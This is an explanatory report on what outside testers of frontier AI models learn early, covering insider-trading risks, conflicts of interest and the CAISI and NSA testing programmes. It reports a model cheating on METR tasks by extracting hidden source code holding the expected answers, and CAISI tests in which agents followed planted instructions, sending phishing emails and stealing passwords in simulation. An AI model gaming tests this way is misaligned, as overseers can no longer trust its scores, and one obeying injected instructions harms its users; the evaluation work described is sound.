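# What the organisers of AI capability tests learn before others, and how they use it

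## What a tester sees that others do not

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as finding flaws in software or solving research mathematics. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and since at least 2022 some have also let outsiders test them, including government institutes, non-profits, firms that charge for the work, and the organisers of contests and public benchmarks. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model. A tester at that stage learns things that the public and the developer's competitors will find out weeks later, or never, including some that are worth money and some that would help an attacker.

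### One evaluation from start to finish

A tester's advantage begins when a developer grants access. The developer chooses who gets the model and in what form, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists among the field's basic problems. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their internal parameters. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But those models were already public, so METR had no head start.

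For a closed model, the arrangement looks more like the one METR (2026) described in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Models with reduced safeguards refuse fewer dangerous requests, so a tester can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give such models to the US government's testing centre too.

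A tester typically knows much more than the public but a good deal less than the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside testers can send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that few have seen the live systems that developers use internally. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, though *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) already reports tension over what those evaluators may publish.

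Evaluators also have little time in the early-access window, which runs from their first use of a model to its wider release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with an AI model's help. They range from three working days, for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with Claude Opus 4.6, to four weeks, for METR with GPT-5. The European Union's code of practice for such models calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

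Once evaluators have access to a model, they work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI let Anthropic's model use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still rising when it reached the limit, so a tester who allowed more tokens would probably have seen a stronger model than AISI did.

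The evaluator then scores the model, ideally on a held-out set of questions kept from the developer so that nobody can have trained the model on them. Even with good questions, the score can depend on judgement. METR rates models by "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and trusted none of them, but an evaluator could publish only one and leave readers unaware of the other two.

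The developer hears the results first. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary findings on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left OpenAI six days to act on anything METR had found.

What the public hears afterwards varies a lot. ARC Prize, a non-profit whose ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release and does not let sponsors delay publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. The US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still unreleased models. NIST's announcement did not name those models or give their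 scores.

### Five kinds of knowledge

By the end of all this an evaluator may know five rather different things, each with an honest use and a selfish one.

One thing a tester sees before others is how capable a model is. AISI used its result on Mythos Preview to warn that the model could break into weakly defended systems and that more models like it were likely to follow. It advised organisations to keep up with security updates and control access to their systems. Someone who had the same result a week before publication could instead have traded shares in companies whose prices the news was going to move.

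An evaluator who knows a model's release date can time a warning well, or press software makers to release fixes before a model that is good at hacking reaches the public. People can also bet on the date. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts at Polymarket, a site for wagers on future events, that had bet on a new OpenAI model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes a larger case, in which 13 new accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the unveiling, staked $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser. Gizmodo's story points to people inside OpenAI, not evaluators, but an evaluator halfway through a one-week testing window can make a good guess at the date. METR's *How we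 protect confidential information* (2026) lists forecasting on public prediction markets among the mistakes its staff could easily make.

Specific weaknesses are the most dangerous thing testers learn about. Some are in the model, such as a phrasing that gets past its safety filter. Others are in somebody else's software, when a model under test finds a flaw that nobody knew about. Testers should report a weakness to whoever can fix it rather than exploit or sell it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to have more access, but acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case, though a single attack could do serious harm.

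A tester can compare rival developers' models, which helps anyone who has to set a threshold, such as the score above which a model needs stricter security. AISI could see that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's score alone would not have shown whether it was an outlier or typical of new models. A tester could also use the ranking selfishly, by selling it to an investor or to the developer who is behind.

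Contests also show the organiser which people are skilled. ARC Prize (2025) required entrants to hand over their solutions before seeing their final scores, and required prize-winners to publish their methods. For a while, only the organiser knows who did well and how. It can use this knowledge to award the prize fairly and to spread the methods. It could also hire the best entrants before a competitor has heard of them.

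### What none of the developers knows

The comparison between rivals is the only one of the five items that no developer can supply. Suppose that companies A and B each have an unreleased model. A has studied its own model for months and knows it better than any evaluator will, but it has not seen B's, and B has not seen A's. An evaluator with access to both models knows which is ahead. Neither company knows this, and both would like to. If A knew it was comfortably ahead, it could take another month for safety testing, and if it knew it was behind, it might hurry the release or cut the price.

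In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Testers can leak what they learn from such access even through remarks that name nobody. METR tells its staff to avoid saying "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". An ordinary commentator who said this would be giving an opinion, but someone who has just used several unreleased models would be revealing what those models can't do. Even a truthful "we don't have access to that one" helps listeners work out by elimination which models the tester does have. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a leak that is harder to see.

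In an idealised example, five developers each release a model every 90 days, on independent schedules, and each gives the same evaluator 30 days of early access, a length that also appears in US policy. On a random day, the evaluator has a 30/90, or 1/3, chance of holding a given developer's unreleased model, so the chance that it holds none of the five is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. It therefore holds at least one unreleased model about 87% of the time, and 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 of them on average, while each developer knows only its own.

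To compare unreleased rivals the evaluator needs at least two at once, and this figure is much more sensitive to the length of the window:

| Early-access window | At least one unreleased model | Two or more | Average number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 87% | 54% | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 45% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 7 days | 33% | 5% | 0.4 |

Cutting the window from 30 days to 10 roughly halves the time during which the evaluator knows something about the next release, and cuts the time during which the evaluator can rank two coming releases to less than a fifth. Some windows have been even shorter. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Short windows limit what evaluators learn early, but they also make the tests worse. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun the ones that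 failed.

The 87% figure assumes that the five developers' release dates are independent of one another. If they instead released one model every 18 days, a 30-day window would leave the evaluator with at least one unreleased model at all times. If all five released on the same day, the evaluator would hold five models for 30 days and then none for 60, so the 87% would drop to 33%. The average number of unreleased models held is 1.7 in every case. Real releases probably tend to bunch, since the companies watch each other. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. An evaluator with early access to both would have known how they ranked when that information was most valuable.

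The example also assumes that all five companies use the same evaluator and that each releases the same model the evaluator tested. The released model often differs slightly from the tested one, because developers keep changing it during the window.

### When the questions reach the developer

Information also runs the other way. A closed model sits on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there, and a company that stores incoming prompts ends up with a copy of the exam. (A sponsor may get the questions more directly, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that it paid for.)

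ARC Prize splits its hidden questions into two sets. For the second version of its test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks, which commercial models have already been tested on, and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring of its contest. Contest entries run without internet access, which excludes any model hosted on a company's servers. The leading closed models are therefore never tested on the fully private tasks.

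ARC Prize asks developers to agree to keep no data from the semi-private tasks, and it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models may do better on the public ones because developers can train on them, so a shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. ARC Prize admits that some leakage is possible anyway.

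The arrangement broke down in June 2026. Anthropic began to keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to catch misuse, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had said that it would not train new models on the stored data, in a passage that commenters quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. That may well have been true, but an outsider has no easy way to check it, and a leaked question cannot be made secret again. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after complaints from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch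 addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement, a safeguard system that is meant to give customers the same privacy as keeping no data.

A developer may not need to see the questions if it knows what kind to expect. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on the third version of the test (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by another author, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5. This evidence is only suggestive, since Anthropic has not explained the gain and nothing shows that it trained the model on the actual tasks.

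### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a second interest that could interfere with a duty, whether or not it does. MIT's research rules (2017) similarly address the "possibility of bias" and rely heavily on disclosure. On this definition, an evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict from the first day, even if the eventual report is entirely fair. A researcher who reveals a confidential release date over lunch has broken a duty without having a conflict.

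Evaluators have different policies on money from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their users and developers, generally charges the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories, names the donors and says they get no influence over the tests.

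Testers can also have a second interest other than money. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who called it "the best model we've ever tested". He may have been right. But praise from a tester helps a developer, and a tester who wants access to the next model has reason to keep the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts that dependence as a potential conflict of interest in its own right, and unpaid evaluators have it too.

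## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing American and Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five competing American developers to test their models before release, so it can rank models that the companies cannot compare on their own. It also tests open-weight Chinese models, which requires no agreement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and the department also expects CAISI to help American AI companies compete.

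### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the organisation as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

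In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also mentions duties that had little to do with measurement, such as guarding American technology against foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In its AI Action Plan, the administration then told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

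On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit its new instructions. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both were ongoing.

By November 2026 the centre's name had changed again, to CAISSI, and NIST was writing "SI" where it used to write "AI", as in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The likely cause is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which NASA cites as its reason for updating pages such as *What is Super Intelligence?* by Friesen (2024). Nearly all the published tests carry the older name, CAISI.

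### What the agreements provide

Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after their release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the tests can take place in classified settings, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement. Testers may need secret questions and answers to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a government network. Classified testing allows them to use such material, but it also makes the results more likely to stay secret.

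Evaluators from other agencies may also take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. ETCentric lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners. Their expertise is useful because a nuclear specialist can judge a model's answer about uranium much better than a software engineer can. But every agency that takes part also learns what capabilities are coming, and some have their own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

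NIST says the purposes of the agreements include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". CAISI therefore has to assess whether a model is dangerous, and also whether it is better than China's models and by how much.

In return, the developers get expert criticism. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that in 2025 CAISI and its British counterpart found security problems in both companies' systems, and that both made improvements as a result. NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details, so the companies largely decided how much the public would learn.

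CAISI's opinion may also come to affect which companies sell AI to the government. NIST says the centre has an understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy. Developers would then be giving their unreleased models to people who advise one of their largest potential customers, which would give them reason to cooperate with the tests and to care a great deal about the scores.

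### The change of director in spring 2026

The director oversees tests of unreleased models from five rival developers, so ties to any one of them matter. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for only a few days in April 2026. Axios wrote that the administration had reportedly pushed him out after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Mitchell's article described the episode as a change of plan, and its publisher later withdrew a statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so he may have stayed there in another role.

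Axios gave no reason for his removal, and it isn't clear whether his past at Anthropic was the cause. Both outlets identify him by his former employer, but mentioning it in a headline is weak evidence of a motive.

The worry would have been reasonable, whoever held it. Someone who has recently left a laboratory may still own its shares and will probably have friends there, and OpenAI might hesitate to give a model without safeguards to a competitor's former employee. But a rule against hiring from the laboratories would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Apollo Research bans people from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. That works for ordinary staff, but a director with such an interest would have to stay out of much of the agency's main work.

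### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

By 5 May 2026, NIST had published results for only about one in ten of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed. The published results covered a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*), DeepSeek V4 Pro, and at least one American model that the old Safety Institute had tested jointly with Britain. The share is probably lower for American models, because NIST's wording ties the count of 40 to agreements with developers, and NIST has announced no such agreements with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

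The public now learns CAISI's scores for American models mainly when CAISI compares Chinese models with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a Chinese model, but its appendix also gives results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and must turn each into the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

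### Testing a rival without its consent

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It ran the model on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai, so the company could not refuse the test, set conditions or see the questions. CAISI could therefore use PortBench, its private software test, without risking that Z.ai would store a copy. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so those American companies were better placed than Z.ai to collect CAISI's secret questions.

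A tester who runs a model alone can also underrate it by setting it up badly. To guard against that, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce the company's published scores on two public tests.

Access is harder in the days between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, NIST and Britain jointly published a first assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wide.

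Anyone else can test open weights too. Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described tests of GLM-5.2 by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. The article appeared nine days after GLM-5.2's release and more than three weeks before CAISI published anything on the model.

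CAISI's advantage over such firms is in testing the American models. It measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model, switched off. Refusals may make the public versions look weaker to outside testers. This could explain part of CAISI's disagreement with Graphistry and Semgrep, although those firms also used different tests.

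A tester can know something before investors do even when a model's weights are open. Z.ai's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and by 17 July the company's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion. CAISI completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. For those nine days, its staff knew that the US government would call GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but well behind the best American models. Nothing suggests that anyone traded on this. CAISI had no contract with Z.ai, so any duty its staff had to keep the findings secret came from the rules for federal employees, not from a confidentiality agreement like those American developers can demand.

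### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

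The security results were more lopsided. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

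The study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, followed on 1 May 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a partial run) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
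| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

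To turn these scores into a single rating, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for how hard each test was, so it can compare two models even if they did not take exactly the same tests.

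CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 999 and V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

The Center estimates the lag in months by finding an older American model of about the same ability. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek chose the tests for its report, and V4 Pro did worse on several that the company left out.

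### Why estimates of the lag differ

Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured the lag, but only in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This looks like a disagreement with CAISI's 8 months. When the results are listed by model and subject, most of it disappears:

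| Tester | Subject | Chinese model | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Five subjects combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
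| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The American and British governments agree on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both matched it with the same American model. CAISI's 8-month figure is for an earlier, weaker Chinese model and covers a wider range of subjects. The British headline range also slightly understates how far V4 Pro lagged. In the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best American models at hacking even when it was new.

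Chinese models also came closer on short, separate puzzles than on a 32-step attack, which requires long planning and where one hard step can stop a model. UK AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a general lag of four to eight months, based on other people's data.

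All these figures use public release dates, which probably understates the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai likely releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If an American company holds a finished model for three months before release, and a Chinese company finishes and releases a match five months after that, the published lag is five months but the models were finished eight months apart. Only someone who has seen the unreleased American models can make that correction, and CAISI has seen some of them. The chart in its V4 Pro study includes only publicly released models, so the government may well have a better estimate of the lag than the one it has published.

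The lag may also have stayed short since the summer. UK AISI had warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. If GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview, it arrived about four months later.

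### Did CAISI choose flattering comparisons?

An evaluator whose orders include promoting American dominance has a motive to pick comparisons that favour American models. Lutnick added to the suspicion of bias when he commented on the first DeepSeek study, saying it was clear that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But those are a politician's words, and CAISI has published enough of its methods for outsiders to check the work itself for bias.

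Some of the evidence about CAISI's fairness is reassuring. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so it could not drop the tests that the model did well on. When it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's own prompt, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It also published a result that favoured Z.ai, reporting that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2. British testers, who have no orders to promote American companies, matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same American model as CAISI had.

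The weighting of the tests is more debatable. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight and divides each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. V4 Pro took only one benchmark in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so each counts for a fifth of its rating, while PortBench, one of two in its subject, counts for a tenth. These are the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most, and they make up about half of its rating. If all nine tests had counted equally, these three would have made up a third, and CAISI would probably have estimated a shorter lag. CAISI built or assembled two of the three. The weighting is still defensible, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are at most seven points apart on the other six tests, and tests on which every good model gets nearly everything right are little help in telling which is best. PortBench and the semi-private ARC tasks are also harder to train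 for, since they are not public. But nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, so readers have to take its fairness largely on trust.

The price comparison depends heavily on which American model is used. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because that was the only American model left after it excluded those that were clearly weaker on public tests or cost significantly more per token. The second criterion removes expensive American models before prices are compared. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, the model closest to it on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's figure is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model and would never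 have considered Opus, but a reader who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how cheap V4 Pro is for an attacker. CAISI was open about its selection rule, and it concluded that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks it compared.

CAISI's tests of safeguards also favour American models somewhat. It tested those models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded it would run it. That is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could do with the weights. CAISI acknowledges that a business using GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service might get a different result.

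There is better evidence of one-sidedness in which findings become public. CAISI publishes reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan requires, but American developers hear about flaws in their own models privately and may announce the fixes themselves. Even if every report were fair, the public record would still make American models look safer than CAISI knows them to be.

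### The June 2026 halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The order, signed a week earlier, sets up classified tests of AI hacking ability. The Journal's headline linked the pause to growing national-security concerns. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

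This makes some sense. If one agency classifies a model's hacking scores while another publishes similar ones, the secrecy achieves little. Spies can also use detailed public scores to decide which model to steal, and foreign developers can use them to see how far they have to go. These reasons apply much more strongly to unreleased American models than to Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

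Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter sent on 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the White House's science policy director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He accepted that the security concerns are real, mentioning the theft of American technology and attempts to poison models' training data, but argued that published results help American developers and benchmark builders and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), put the case in terms of America's "competitive edge".

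He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", and he did not ask CAISI to reveal what it knows about unreleased American models. Revealing that would make developers much less willing to hand the models over. Both CAISI studies he cited were about DeepSeek, and publishing them exposes no American secrets.

The centre resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models within six weeks of the Journal's story. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, followed by assessments of Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It is unclear whether Budd's letter had any influence, or whether the White House withdrew its instruction or had never meant it to cover Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs into late November, shows no separate evaluation of an American model since the halt.

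## The National Security Agency's classified tests of AI hacking ability

The White House was setting up a second testing programme around the National Security Agency (NSA) when it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and defends the networks that carry American military and classified information. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides how good at hacking an AI model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Both the tests and the threshold are secret.

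The NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, so it has reason to want a model that is good at hacking as well as to worry about one. CAISI, by contrast, can do little with such a model except measure it.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

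The order gives the NSA's director the power to set the benchmark's threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model scored. Developers can ask the government whether a particular model is covered. The order does not specify which official answers, though Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the director decides whether a model is covered. The ambiguity makes little practical difference, because whoever runs a secret test and sets a secret pass mark can decide which models pass.

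Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quoted him as saying that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can buy access to them like anyone else. But the NSA can't test an unreleased model that the developer has kept to itself, so the developer has more say before release than Koopman suggests.

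If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations such as banks or power grid operators that get the model early to strengthen their defences. If these partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government has it up to 44 days before the public. In the earlier example of five developers, a 44-day lead would let the government compare at least two models unknown to the public about 80% of the time, up from 54% with a 30-day lead. The real figure is probably lower, since some developers may not take part and some models won't reach the threshold.

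An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that the laboratories could comply with a 30-day window without delaying their releases. That is plausible if the tests run alongside a developer's own final checks. Thirty days is still slightly longer than the longest window outside evaluators have reported.

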